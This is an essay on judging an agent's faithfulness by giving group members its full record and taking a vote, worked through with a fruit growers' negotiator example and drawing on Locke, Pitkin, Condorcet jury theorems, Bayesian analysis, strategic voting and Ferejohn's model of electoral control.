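# Judging whether an agent serves a group by opening its conduct to the members and taking a vote

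## What the test asks of an agent and of a group

Groups often have an agent (a person, body or system) act on their behalf. Shareholders leave a company to its directors, union members send negotiators to bargain over pay, voters elect a legislature, and some groups now let an AI system act for them. The agent has some freedom to choose how it acts, and the members, whose interests it should serve, usually see only part of what it does. Eventually they want to know whether it has been working for them or for itself.

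One way to judge whether an agent serves a group is to give the members full access to the agent's conduct, then have them vote on whether it acted in the group's interests. This is the approval test. It is attractive because nobody has to define the group's interests in advance or appoint an expert to measure them. The members apply whatever standards they have. It is harder to say how much their verdict is worth, which depends partly on what one takes the verdict to be.

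### The procedure, step by step

Suppose nine fruit growers, each too small to bargain alone, hire a negotiator to sell their joint harvest. She can choose the buyer and agree on the price, the delivery dates and the rules for grading the fruit. After signing a contract, she gives the growers her whole file. They read it and vote on whether she was faithful, meaning that she acted in their interests. They can err by approving an unfaithful negotiator (a false approval) or rejecting a faithful one (a false rejection).

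Even nine people have to settle several things before they vote, beginning with who the members of the group are. Members here are the people whose interests the agent should serve and who hold the votes, but someone can fit one of those descriptions without the other. The growers' pickers, for example, earn more or less depending on the delivery dates the negotiator accepts. If the pickers' interests count but they have no vote, a unanimous yes from the growers does not take those interests into account.

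The record is everything available to the members about the agent's actions, messages, reasons, alternatives and results. A signed contract alone is a poor record because it shows the price but not any better offer the negotiator turned down. Transparency of action is the members' ability to see what the agent did, as when growers read the negotiator's letters to the buyer. Transparency of consequence is their ability to see what came of it, which growers have even if they see only the cheques that arrive in autumn. Full access means both, though the cheques may come long after the vote.

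The wording of the ballot also matters, because a grower could answer "Did she act in the interests of the nine of us?" differently from "Are you content with your price?" or "Should we hire her again?" One grower may think the negotiator entirely honest and still want a sharper one next year, while another may be delighted with a deal that cheated his neighbours.

Splitting the question into parts can change the verdict even when nobody changes their mind. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, illustrates the problem, which he calls the discursive dilemma, with three people who vote on one claim, on another, and on the two together. Majorities can accept each claim and reject the pair. Suppose the growers agree that the negotiator served them only if both the price and the delivery terms were acceptable, and divide like this:

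| Growers | Price acceptable? | Terms acceptable? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three growers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three growers | Yes | No | No |
| Three growers | No | Yes | No |
| All nine | Yes, 6 to 3 | Yes, 6 to 3 | No, 3 to 6 |

The negotiator wins the votes on price and on terms but loses the overall vote. Pettit's simplest remedy is a straw vote, in which the group votes on each issue and checks the result against its earlier votes. If they conflict, the members talk until they agree which vote to give up. If they can't agree, the group has no coherent view to act on. Under the approval test as defined, members vote only on the overall question, so this negotiator fails, though she could fairly object that a majority supported her on every point her critics raised.

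The growers also need a rule for counting votes. Five of nine votes make a simple majority, six make two-thirds, and a unanimity rule lets any one grower block approval, even out of a grudge. Requiring more yes votes makes false approvals rarer and false rejections more common, as long as nobody votes differently because of the new rule. The treatment of absent growers can matter as much as the threshold. If silence counts as a yes, a negotiator will pass when the file is so tedious that growers don't bother to vote.

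Finally, the vote must have consequences. A yes may ratify what the agent did, meaning that the group approves it afterwards and is bound by it (the law generally requires that the people ratifying knew the material facts). It may also release the negotiator's fee. A no may cancel the contract, cost her the fee, or only end her employment. These consequences can affect how members vote. Growers with ripe fruit and no other buyer will approve a contract even if they believe the negotiator was crooked, because otherwise the crop will rot. Separate ballots on the contract and on the negotiator's conduct would keep those judgements apart.

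### Two readings of a yes

Suppose the nine have done all this and have voted yes. There are two quite different views of what they have established.

On the constitutive reading, serving the group means acting in a way that a majority of the members would approve of if they were fully informed about the agent's conduct. On the evidential reading, whether the agent served the group is a separate fact from whether the members approve, and the vote is evidence about it.

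On the constitutive reading, a fully informed vote cannot be wrong. The definition makes the informed majority's approval the condition for faithfulness, so if the growers are fully informed, the negotiator was faithful if a majority approves and not faithful if a majority disapproves. No later discovery could overturn the verdict, because a fact the growers had not taken into account would show only that they had not been fully informed. Anyone who disputes the verdict must therefore find a fault in the procedure, such as a missing letter or a clause that several growers misread.

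On the evidential reading, the growers can read and understand the whole record and still be wrong. Suppose a negotiator is faithful if she chose the available deal that would bring the nine growers the most income over the life of the contract. The growers compare a faithful negotiator's price with last year's, which a frost had pushed up, so they feel cheated and falsely reject her despite having the complete record. The value of a yes vote as evidence therefore depends on how much more likely the growers are to approve faithful negotiators than unfaithful ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 of every 100 negotiators are faithful, and that growers approve 90 percent of the faithful and 30 percent of the unfaithful. They then approve 63 faithful and 9 unfaithful negotiators, so a yes raises the chance that this negotiator is faithful from 70 percent to 87.5 percent. If unfaithful negotiators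 are charming enough that the growers approve 90 percent of them too, a yes leaves the chance at 70 percent.

Pettit draws a similar contrast when he explains how a group comes to have a mind. Following Thomas Hobbes, he imagines a group whose members agree to go along with a spokesperson. When the spokesperson declares what the group wants, the declaration makes it so. Bad evidence about the group's mind cannot have misled the spokesperson, who was not relying on such evidence. A reporter describing someone's attitudes does rely on evidence, which may be bad. On the constitutive reading, the growers' vote is like the authorised spokesperson's declaration, and on the evidential reading it is like the reporter's description. But Pettit's argument covers what a group seeks and thinks, not what is in its interests. The nine growers can make holding out for a high price their aim by voting for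 it, though voting that it was profitable does not make it so. The parallel therefore supports the constitutive reading much better when the dispute is over the negotiator's instructions than when it is over whether she left the growers better off.

The constitutive reading also fits poorly with how members vote. A grower deciding whether the negotiator served the group looks at the rival offers and the correspondence. She does not try to predict how the nine will vote, though on this reading that would be the direct way to answer the question. A defender can reword the ballot to "Do you approve?", let each grower judge by whatever she cares about, and say that the total defines service to the group. This solves the problem, but it means that if five growers knowingly approve a deal that enriches them at the expense of the other four, the negotiator was faithful by definition. The evidential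 reading avoids that result, but it requires someone to supply an account of the group's interests that does not come from the vote.

### Locke, Pitkin and Connolly

The idea that people who give a trust should judge how the trustee kept it is old. In his *Second Treatise* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke held that a legislature has its power only in trust, for certain ends, and that the people may take it back when the legislature acts against those ends. In section 240 he writes that "The People shall be Judge" of whether that has happened. He reasons that a man who appoints a deputy is the one to judge whether the deputy has done well, and must be able to dismiss him. Locke sees no reason for a different rule in politics, where the welfare of millions is at stake.

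Locke gives the members authority to decide, but he doesn't guarantee that they decide correctly. He writes that in doubtful cases the body of the people is the proper umpire, because they gave the trust and know how far they meant it to extend. This gives some support to the constitutive reading, since the people's word about what they meant comes close to being the fact itself. But he also says that God alone is judge of the right, so the people's verdict can be the last one available on earth and still be mistaken. Many institutions that hold such votes need only the authority to decide.

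The *Second Treatise*, however, provides no ballot and no record for the people to read, and their power comes into play only when the government has dissolved. Locke relied instead on misrule being plain to see. He thought a governor who really means well will inevitably make his people see and feel it, just as a father cannot hide from his children that he loves them. The approval test in effect replaces this large assumption with a demand for disclosure. Locke answered the objection that the people are ignorant and always discontented by saying that they are slow to move and put up with a great deal before they act. This has some force as a defence against false rejection but does nothing about false approval, since people who are slow to turn on a decent ruler are also slow to turn on a bad one.

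In 1967 the political theorist Hanna Pitkin gave the modern discussion its standard definition of representing, which is "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them" (quoted in Cohen 2022, *The inter-est between us*). These two requirements can conflict, and Pitkin wanted both. A representative who merely copies what the represented would do is no use to them. A grower who doesn't understand contracts would probably sign a bad one if left to himself, and he hired a negotiator to avoid that. So the representative must act on her own judgement. Yet she must not be persistently at odds with what the represented want, and when she does go against their wishes she needs a good reason that appeals to their interests. By this standard, the negotiator must answer a single no vote from the growers, but the vote need not prove her unfaithful. If the growers vote no after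 every sale and she can never explain herself to their satisfaction, the case against her is much stronger.

Pitkin's account belongs with the evidential reading, because it allows wishes and interests to differ. Cohen illustrates the difference with healthcare, which can be *in* a woman's interest whether or not she *has* an interest in having it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* treats objective interests as the key to Pitkin's theory but adds that she never adequately specified how to identify them. That gap matters in a case Cohen recounts, Karl Marx's claim that France's smallholding peasants voted against their own class interest when they helped to make Louis Bonaparte president in 1848. Either the peasants were mistaken about who would serve them, or Marx, an outsider, had wrongly overruled several million voters on the strength of a theory. Anyone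 who says that an informed group has voted wrongly must likewise justify putting their own view of the group's interests above the group's.

Cohen also describes more radical recent theory, according to which a group's interests do not simply exist before anyone represents it, and representatives help to create the groups they speak for. The growers may have had no common view on delivery dates until the negotiator told them they needed one. If so, their approval at the end is partly her work, which should worry anyone who holds either reading.

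The political theorist William Connolly ties interests to choice without reducing them to what people want today. In *On 'Interests' in Politics* (1972), he observes that every notion of interests seriously proposed refers somewhere to people's wants, preferences and purposes. He defines one policy as more in a person's interest than another if that person would choose it after experiencing the results of both. *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* similarly defines interests as what citizens would prefer if they had all information, including information about the others involved.

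Both definitions make a person's own choice the standard, which seems to favour the constitutive reading, but the standard is the choice of someone who has tried both options. Nobody at the growers' meeting can make that choice. The nine will live through a season under the contract they got, but they can only read about the offer that the negotiator refused, though the file may describe it well. Their actual vote is therefore evidence of what they would choose if they had tried both. This narrows the gap between the two readings considerably. On the constitutive reading, an informed vote is infallible only if "informed" means more than a real meeting can achieve, so anyone who holds that reading must in practice treat a real vote as fallible. The two readings still differ on whether the vote is evidence of the members' own ideal choice or of some good of theirs that even an ideal choice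 could miss. Connolly's definition also concerns one person at a time, and nine growers who had tried both deals might still split five to four.

### Before or after, one act or a whole term

The growers could vote before the negotiator signs, giving her authority in advance, perhaps by approving a draft or setting a minimum price. They would lose little by voting no, but they would have no results to judge, and the buyer may soon learn a minimum price that nine people know. If they vote after she signs, they can judge the whole negotiation, but it may be too late to undo the deal.

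The same trade-off comes up in public affairs. A blog post, *Political Representation* (2006), applies an argument by the political theorist Jane Mansbridge to New Zealand's trade talks with China, which Russel Norman, co-leader of the country's Green party, had criticised for their secrecy. The post argues that, if Mansbridge is right, the government may properly hold the talks in private, provided that it publishes the results and then explains and justifies its decisions, so that voters can judge the justification at the next election. Under this arrangement, "full access" means access afterwards, and it remains unclear how much of the bargaining should be made public in addition to the outcome and the official reasons.

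A vote may also cover a single act or a whole term in office, as when ancient Athens audited its officials at the end of their year. Locke thought it was the longer view that revealed intentions. People will bear great mistakes and bad laws without revolt, he wrote, but "a long train of Abuses" all tending the same way makes the design visible. He compares the people to a passenger whose captain keeps resuming a course for Algiers after wind, leaks or lack of provisions force the ship off it. Bad luck or an honest misjudgement by the negotiator could explain one low price, but it is hard to explain five in five years that way when all come from the same buyer.

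The drawback of judging a whole term is that one ballot covers everything the agent did. A grower who votes yes on a five-year term may be forgiving one bad contract for the sake of four good ones, and nobody reading the tally can tell. A vote on a term also tends to serve two purposes: sanctioning, which rewards or punishes past conduct, and selection, which keeps good agents and removes bad ones. A negotiator who once took a bribe but has since convincingly reformed might deserve a no vote as punishment and a yes vote to stay on.

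### What has to hold

Whichever reading one prefers, a real vote is informative only under certain conditions. Seven of them are open to evidence.

- The record is complete. If the negotiator settled the price over lunch and wrote none of it down, the growers can read the whole file and miss the one conversation that mattered.
- The members can understand it. Access to a grading formula is of little help to a grower who cannot work out what it does to his income. Four hundred pages may defeat people whom forty would have informed.
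- They judge independently. Nine growers who all follow the one neighbour who read the file have supplied one opinion, counted nine times. The agent may also work on the voters directly. Locke counted it a breach of trust for a ruler to win over electors with promises or threats, and a negotiator who dines with five growers before the meeting is doing something similar on a small scale.
- Their interests are shared. Where a contract pays well for large fruit and badly for small, the growers with the better orchards can outvote the rest, and the tally measures the size of a faction. Locke conceded a version of this when he wrote that injustice to an unfortunate few does not stir the majority.
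- The right people vote. A grower who is also the buyer's business partner has something to gain that the others do not. A disinterested vote counts only members who gain nothing from the agent's conduct that other members do not also gain. Excluding the partner is easy enough, but somebody has to decide who else to exclude, and the negotiator should not be that person.
- They have a real alternative. Growers who can find no other buyer and no other negotiator will approve nearly anything, and their approval says little about her conduct.
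- Inspection does not spoil the conduct inspected. A negotiator who knows that nine growers will read every letter may refuse a sensible concession because it would look weak on paper, or move the frank part of the bargaining to the telephone.

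## Theory: when an informed vote finds out the truth

We assume for now that the nine growers want the same thing from their negotiator, so no majority can gain at the others' expense. They differ only in what they believe about her conduct. Their vote then pools nine opinions about a fact. Since the eighteenth century, mathematicians have studied how often such votes are right.

Their results, called jury theorems, require a right answer that does not depend on who votes, what the voters say to each other or how the group counts the ballots, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. The theorems therefore suit the evidential reading. Someone who holds the constitutive reading can use them only to ask how often a real meeting votes as a fully informed one would.

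### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the first jury theorem in 1785. He considered a group choosing by majority between two answers, one of which is right. He assumed that every member has the same chance p of being right, that p is above one half, and that one member's being right has no bearing on whether another is. If the number of members, n, is odd, then:

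Probability that the majority is right = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding the terms for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of members who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n. For the growers, the formula adds up the chances that exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine of them judge the negotiator correctly. If each is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability about 0.73. With 101 growers the figure is about 0.98, and it approaches 1 as the group gets larger. Each vote is like a toss of a coin biased towards the truth, so the more votes there are, the likelier it is that most of them are right.

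Adding voters magnifies a tendency to be wrong in the same way. If each grower is right with probability 0.4, a majority vote of nine growers is right only about 27 percent of the time, and a vote of 101 about 2 percent. Opening the vote to more people helps only with questions that those people tend to get right.

The wording of the ballot can decide whether voters are likely to answer correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that very specific truths are hard to recognise, so a panel may be able to tell that the world will warm and still miss that it will warm by exactly 2.3 degrees. "Did she get the best price that any buyer would have paid?" is too specific in the same way. Even if she did, the file usually can't rule out that some buyer would have paid slightly more, so most growers may answer no. They are more likely to answer "Did she act in our interests?" correctly.

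### Nine readers of one file

The approval test gives every member the same record, which makes their votes less independent. Suppose the growers find the file too long and all rely on one summary, which is right 60 percent of the time. Then all nine vote the same way, and the majority is right 60 percent of the time. Adding more growers wouldn't change that. Shareholders who all follow one proxy adviser, a firm that recommends how to vote, are in this position. A secret ballot stops growers from influencing one another's votes, but they still all rely on the same summary.

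Even a little copying between neighbours does similar damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model in which each member copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. If every grower is right 60 percent of the time when judging alone, and the others copy the leader one time in five, then each of them is right with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 when the leader is wrong. That is just under half, so the majority of a large enough group will be wrong too. On these figures, a vote of nine growers is right about 68 percent of the time, while a vote of many thousands is right only 60 percent of the time, no better than the leader alone.

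Even if every grower reads the file carefully and alone, the evidence in it limits what they can find out. In Condorcet's model, the truth acts directly on each vote, but in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004), it affects the votes only through the shared evidence. For example, if an innocent person's hair blows to a crime scene, the jurors may all reason well about the hair and still all convict.

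In the model, q is the chance that the record points an ideal reader to the truth, and p is the chance that an ordinary member reads the record as the ideal reader would. If M is Condorcet's probability that a majority of the group reads it that way, given p, the majority is right with probability qM + (1 − q)(1 − M). The second term covers the cases in which the record misleads and the majority reaches the truth by misreading it.

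If q is 0.8 and p is 0.7, each grower is right 62 percent of the time. The table compares growers who all rely on this record with equally accurate growers who each have independent evidence.

| Members voting | Majority right, independent evidence | Majority right, one shared record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 9 | 77% | 74% |
| 101 | 99% | 80% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 80% |

Extra readers correct one another's misreadings, but they can't supply a letter missing from the file. Once the group has a few dozen competent readers, it gains more by improving the record than by adding readers, for instance by asking the rival buyers for their copies of the correspondence. A grower who knows one of those buyers improves the vote more than another careful reader of the same pages.

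Dietrich and Spiekermann, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, have tried to repair the premises of Condorcet's theorem. They start from a conflict between two of them, that votes are independent and that voters are competent. Votes are independent only if we hold fixed everything the voters have in common, such as the file, the discussion and the room's temperature. But some combinations of these circumstances are misleading, and in those a typical voter is wrong more often than right. Averaging over good and bad circumstances makes the voters competent again, but it also makes their votes correlated. So the two premises are each plausible, but almost never for the same description of the problem.

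*Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013) keeps the premise that votes are independent given the common circumstances, but requires only that members *tend* to be competent. This means that, for any amount, circumstances in which a member's chance of being right exceeds one half by that amount are at least as common as those in which it falls short by that amount. Under these premises, "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". The reliability of a very large group approaches the probability that circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral. For example, each grower might be right with probability 0.8 on the 60 percent of files that are clear, 0.5 on the 20 percent that leave them guessing, and 0.2 on the 20 percent that mislead them. Nine growers would then reach the right verdict about 69 percent of the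 time, and no number of growers could get beyond 70 percent.

This theorem is far more believable, though its weaker premise may still be too strong for the approval test. The theorem assumes that circumstances are misleading by chance, but in the test the agent often writes the record, and an unfaithful negotiator has an incentive to make it misleading. If she misleads the growers who judge her more often than not, they no longer tend to be competent, and adding more of them makes a false approval more likely. Experiments have to measure how often people misjudge agents in practice.

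Discussion looks better under the repaired theorem than on Condorcet's premises, where growers who talk before voting seem to lose their independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann answer that talk adds a common influence, which can be held fixed like the others if the ballots stay secret, and that it usually makes each member more competent. In one of their illustrations, discussion raises a member's chance of being right from 0.4 to 0.8. With nine growers, that would raise the majority's chance of being right from 27 percent to 98 percent. They chose an extreme case, and they accept that discussion sometimes spreads misleading evidence or starts a cascade in which people adopt an opinion because others have. But the growers have different orchards and different experience of buyers, so they have a lot to tell one another.

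### What a yes is worth

The theorems give the chance of a correct verdict. To get from there to the chance that a negotiator who passed was faithful, one can use the odds form of Bayes' rule:

Odds after a yes = odds before × (chance that a faithful agent passes ÷ chance that an unfaithful agent passes)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose 80 percent of negotiators are faithful, so the odds before the vote are 4 to 1. Nine independent growers, each with a 0.6 probability of judging either kind of negotiator correctly, pass 73 percent of the faithful and 27 percent of the unfaithful. The ratio is about 2.75, so passing the vote raises the odds to 11 to 1 and the chance that the negotiator was faithful from 80 to about 92 percent.

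If the group votes no, then on the same figures the chance that the negotiator was faithful falls only to about 59 percent. A group that dismisses every negotiator it votes against will therefore dismiss more faithful ones than unfaithful ones. It would do better to treat a no vote as a reason to investigate.

A grower who approves faithful and unfaithful negotiators equally often casts an uninformative vote, but can still be right most of the time. For example, because most negotiators are faithful, a grower who approves 95 percent of them regardless of conduct is right 77 percent of the time. Members must therefore do better than chance with faithful negotiators and also with unfaithful ones, not just on average.

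Sensible growers can produce a worthless vote. Suppose a grower is 80 percent sure that the negotiator was faithful, then gets a bad impression from the file. If such impressions are right 60 percent of the time, she should now be about 73 percent sure, so her honest vote on whether the negotiator was faithful is still yes. If all nine growers started out equally sure and independently got the same bad impression, all nine would vote yes, even though their combined impressions would lower the chance that the negotiator was faithful to about 9 percent. The group can avoid this by having members report what they found in the file before they give their conclusions.

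Dietrich and List show that in Condorcet's model, the likelihood ratio is p/(1 − p) raised to the power of the margin, meaning the yes votes minus the no votes. If p is 0.6, each vote of margin multiplies the odds by 1.5. A result of five to four raises the 80 percent to 86, seven to two raises it to 97, and nine to nothing raises it to more than 99. Only the margin matters, so a vote of 53 to 48 among 101 growers is exactly as informative as seven to two among nine.

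When voters share one record, a big margin is much weaker evidence. However many people vote yes, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed the chance that a faithful agent's record looks good divided by the chance that an unfaithful agent's record looks good. If the record points to the truth 80 percent of the time for either kind of agent, that ceiling is 4, and even a unanimous vote of a million growers cannot raise the chance that the negotiator was faithful from 80 percent to more than about 94 percent. Dietrich and List point out that if a criminal conviction requires 95 percent certainty, a jury of any size may be unable to provide it. Growers who want to be 95 percent sure before they release the negotiator's fee have the same problem. If unfaithful negotiators edit their files so well that only 30 percent of them look bad, the ceiling falls to about 1.14, and a unanimous yes raises the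 chance only from 80 to 82 percent.

All these calculations assume that p is known, but it seldom is. In *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, Romeijn and Atkinson instead treat all possible levels of competence as equally likely, then revise that belief after the vote. A lopsided vote does suggest that members are responding to something in the record. But suppose an observer thinks the growers are equally likely to be right 40 percent of the time or 60 percent of the time. Their vote then tells the observer nothing about whether the negotiator was faithful, because good judges are as likely to vote eight to one in favor of a faithful negotiator as bad judges are to vote eight to one in favor of an unfaithful one. To find out which kind of judges they are, the observer needs past cases in which the truth was established in some other way.

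Unanimity deserves special suspicion when the agent may have bribed, threatened or otherwise gained control of the voters. *When Consensus Acquits* makes this argument for courts whose judges someone may have captured in this way. An honest court and a captured one look most alike when every judge agrees. The paper treats the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, as having the rule this implies, which is to acquit when the vote to convict is unanimous.

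This effect can be large in the growers' vote. Suppose one in twenty unfaithful negotiators controls all nine votes, and in every other case each grower is independently right with probability 0.6. Nine honest growers would all approve a faithful negotiator only about 1 percent of the time. A unanimous yes is then more likely to come from a controlled vote than from honest approval of a faithful negotiator, and it lowers the chance that she was faithful from 80 percent to about 45 percent. A vote of eight to one in her favor raises it to almost 99 percent. This reversal depends on the growers being poor judges. If each were right 90 percent of the time, honest growers would often all approve a faithful negotiator, and a unanimous yes would again be good evidence that she was faithful.

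### Why members leave the file unread

Growers who are given the file may not read it. The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that voters have little reason to inform themselves, because one vote rarely changes the result. Economists call this rational ignorance.

The incentive to read the file shrinks quickly as the group grows. Suppose the right verdict is worth $1,000 to each grower, and reading the file would raise a grower's chance of being right from 0.6 to 0.8. In a group of nine, her vote decides the outcome only if the other eight split four to four. If each of them is right with probability 0.6, this happens about 23 percent of the time, so reading is worth 0.23 × 0.2 × $1,000, or about $46. In a group of 101, the other hundred split evenly about 1 percent of the time, so reading is worth about $2. Few people would give up an evening for $2.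 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that members of large, anonymous bodies may also feel less responsible and put less effort into their judgements.

Members still have some incentive to read, because ties are more likely when nobody else is informed. If the other hundred members vote at random, they split evenly about 8 percent of the time, and a member who could raise her own chance of being right from one half to 0.8 by reading would gain about $24. So some members may read while the rest rely on them, which would be harmless if the rest also abstained. Three growers who have read the file, each right with probability 0.8, reach the right verdict by majority vote 90 percent of the time. If the other six vote at random too, the group is right only 74 percent of the time.

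Growers who have not read the file therefore help the group by abstaining, as long as the rules do not count silence as a yes. Barring them from voting is harder to justify. The philosopher David Estlund objects that nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who is less competent, so anyone the group excludes could fairly complain of being ruled by others.

César Martinelli, another economist, showed in 2006 that a large electorate can decide well even though, as Downs argued, each member has little reason to become informed. In his model, each voter acquires less information as the electorate grows. But if a little information takes almost no effort to acquire, everyone learns something, and together these small amounts can produce a good decision. By Condorcet's arithmetic, a majority of 10,001 members is right about 98 percent of the time if each member is independently right 51 percent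 of the time.

Martinelli's result may not help the approval test much. The easiest information to get about an agent is usually at the top of the file, where all the members see the same thing. If ten thousand members glance at the same covering letter, together they learn no more than one of them would alone. A group could get nearer to Martinelli's result by giving each member a different short extract to read, perhaps a single week of letters, so that their small efforts at least cover different material. The members would then have to tell each other what they found, since no single extract shows the whole negotiation.

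### Voting against one's own judgement

So far each grower has voted according to her own judgment. Members may have a reason not to do so even when they share one interest. *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, showed this for juries. Under a unanimity rule, a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who privately leans towards innocence can reason that, if her vote matters, the eleven others have seen signs of guilt and are probably right, so she votes to convict. But if the others reason in the same way, she can't infer from their votes that they saw signs of guilt.

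Suppose the growers' rules require all nine to approve. Each grower initially thinks the negotiator is equally likely to be good or bad, considers a wrong approval as bad as a wrong rejection, and forms a private impression that is right with probability 0.6. In equilibrium, where no grower can do better by changing only her own way of voting, growers with a good impression of the negotiator always vote yes, and growers with a bad impression vote yes about 78 percent of the time. The results are as follows.

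| Rule and behaviour | Unfaithful negotiators who pass | Faithful negotiators who fail |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, honest voting | 27% | 27% |
| Unanimity, honest voting | 0.03% | 99% |
| Unanimity, strategic voting | 27% | 57% |

With honest voters, a unanimity rule nearly eliminates false approval but rejects almost everyone. With strategic voters, it still rejects more than half of the faithful agents, and its rate of false approval is slightly higher than under majority rule, though the difference disappears in rounding. Adding members does not solve the problem, since Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that error rates in very large juries approach zero under every other fixed threshold but stay above a positive minimum under unanimity. A group that demands unanimity because it fears false approval may therefore reject many faithful agents without making false approval less likely.

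Some people do vote like this. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) gave groups of three or six people a jury-like task under a majority or unanimity rule, with or without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. The game theory predicted these individual votes well, but the groups' verdicts less well.

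Coughlan (1997), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that the model leaves out mistrials and discussion among jurors. A real jury must usually be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, so a lone vote against conviction causes a mistrial, not an acquittal. A juror's vote can then also be decisive when all the others favour acquittal, so she can no longer infer guilt from the fact that her vote is decisive. Coughlan showed that adding either mistrials or discussion to the model can make honest voting an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

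Both remedies are easy for a group that judges an agent. Before the binding vote, it can hold a show of hands on what members found in the file, so that nobody has to guess the others' impressions by supposing that her own vote is decisive. It can also decide that a split vote sends the matter back for more evidence, without clearing or condemning the negotiator. Feddersen was less hopeful that discussion would arise by itself, telling Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

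Discussion works best if the growers would agree once they had shared everything. If one would condemn the negotiator on slight evidence and another only on overwhelming evidence, each has a reason to slant what she reports. Coughlan proved that, in the classical model, members who might still disagree after pooling their information will not pool all of it honestly. In *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013) changed the model so that the pieces of information members hold can be more or less consistent with one another. Full sharing followed by honest voting then became an equilibrium in many cases where disagreement remained possible.

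Strategic voting is probably a minor worry in a very large group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each member's chance of deciding the result is so small that even a slight wish to be sincere outweighs the expected gain from voting strategically. But that chance is also too small to discourage a member from voting yes because she likes the negotiator, or no because she had a bad harvest.

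## Theory: when members' interests conflict

Suppose now that every grower has read and understood the negotiator's whole file. Pooling opinions can't improve the verdict, because nobody is mistaken about what she did. But if the growers no longer all want the same thing, they can still approve an unfaithful agent.

### Buying a majority

The harvest sells for $90,000. A faithful negotiator pays each of the nine growers $10,000. An unfaithful one pays five growers $11,000 each, pays the other four nothing, and keeps $35,000. The growers can see all of this in the file. If each grower votes for the arrangement that pays him more, the unfaithful negotiator wins approval by five votes to four.

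The five know that she kept 35, but they are still better off with her than with an honest negotiator. The four lose 40, of which she gains 35 and the five gain 5 between them. In general, an agent who needs m votes out of n can pay m members slightly more than their fair share and keep almost (n − m)/n of the proceeds. In a large group that votes by simple majority, this is nearly half.

Adding growers would not help, because these votes are not random errors that cancel out. Growers with the same motive can also vote out a faithful negotiator, if five of them expect a successor to pay them 11.

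If the ballot question were "Did she act in the interests of all nine?", honest answers would expose the unfaithful negotiator, since all nine growers know the answer is no. But a secret ballot, which protects growers from pressure, also lets the five answer yes because of their cheques without having to defend that answer.

Limiting the vote to disinterested members would exclude the five, and the remaining four would reject her unanimously. But honest contracts also favour some members. If the buyer pays more for large fruit and five growers have it, excluding them means a faithful negotiator is judged only by the four growers she was least able to please.

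### Ferejohn's threshold

Growers might protect themselves by deciding in advance how well the negotiator must do to keep her job. The political scientist John Ferejohn modelled this kind of rule for elected officials in *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (1986). He begins with a single voter, who could equally be a group whose members agree about everything.

The voter sets a threshold, K. The official then observes the conditions for that term, θ, which the voter never sees, and chooses an amount of effort, a. The voter receives a × θ and keeps the official if this is at least K. All candidates have the same abilities and motives, so the voter cannot select a better one and uses the vote only to sanction.

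An official who wants to stay never does more than she must, so her effort is either K/θ or zero. If φ(a) is what effort costs her, she makes the effort only when:

φ(K/θ) ≤ δ(value of being in office next term − value of being out of office)

Here δ is the discount she applies to the future. The whole right-hand side is what keeping the job is worth to her now.

Suppose, in the growers' case, that conditions are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the negotiator will put in up to 80 units of effort to keep her job. If the growers set the threshold at 20, she meets it whenever conditions are at least 0.25, which is three quarters of the time, so they get 15 on average. If they set it at 60, she tries only a quarter of the time, and they again get 15 on average. Their best threshold is 40, which she meets half the time, for an average of 20.

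Even the best threshold therefore removes the negotiator half the time. Those who lose their jobs shirked only because conditions made reaching the target take too much effort to be worthwhile, and their replacements would have done the same. Voting no under this rule keeps up the incentive to work, but the growers learn nothing about her character from the result. The threat is credible because they lose nothing by replacing her with someone identical. Ferejohn also finds that voters can demand more when the office is more valuable, and less when an official who loses it has a good chance of returning. Growers who tend to rehire negotiators they voted out can therefore demand less.

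In Ferejohn's model, the voter sees the consequences of the official's actions but not the actions themselves. Ferejohn compares this with an earlier model by the economist Robert Barro, in which the voter has full information and can demand so much effort that the official is indifferent between staying in office and leaving. A united group therefore has a lot to gain from seeing what its agent does.

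The results change when there are several voters and the official decides how to divide the proceeds among them. Each voter sets a threshold for his own share. If all nine growers demand 10, the negotiator pays five of them and gives the others nothing. One of the four left out would rather have 9 than nothing, so he lowers his demand, and she pays him instead of one of the five. The grower she dropped then offers to settle for 8. The growers undercut one another until they all demand zero, and the negotiator then keeps her job without making any effort. Ferejohn proves that this is the model's only equilibrium.

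So the unfaithful negotiator who paid 11 paid more than she had to. If growers compete to be in her majority, she doesn't have to match what an honest negotiator would pay. Letting the growers read her file does not stop this, because a grower who is left out gains by undercutting the others however much he knows about her conduct. Rival candidates do not stop it either, because a challenger can promise five growers more but would have every reason to break the promise once in the job.

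Ferejohn's remedy is for voters to judge by a common measure. If all nine growers judge the negotiator by the total that reaches the group instead of by their own cheques, he in effect faces one voter again, and the group recovers all the control it had in the first model. Political scientists call this sociotropic voting. Ferejohn concedes that voters will disagree about which measure to use, and that candidates will tempt some of them back to voting for their own shares. He thinks an agreement on a measure can still hold once made, because keeping it never requires anyone to vote against his own interests.

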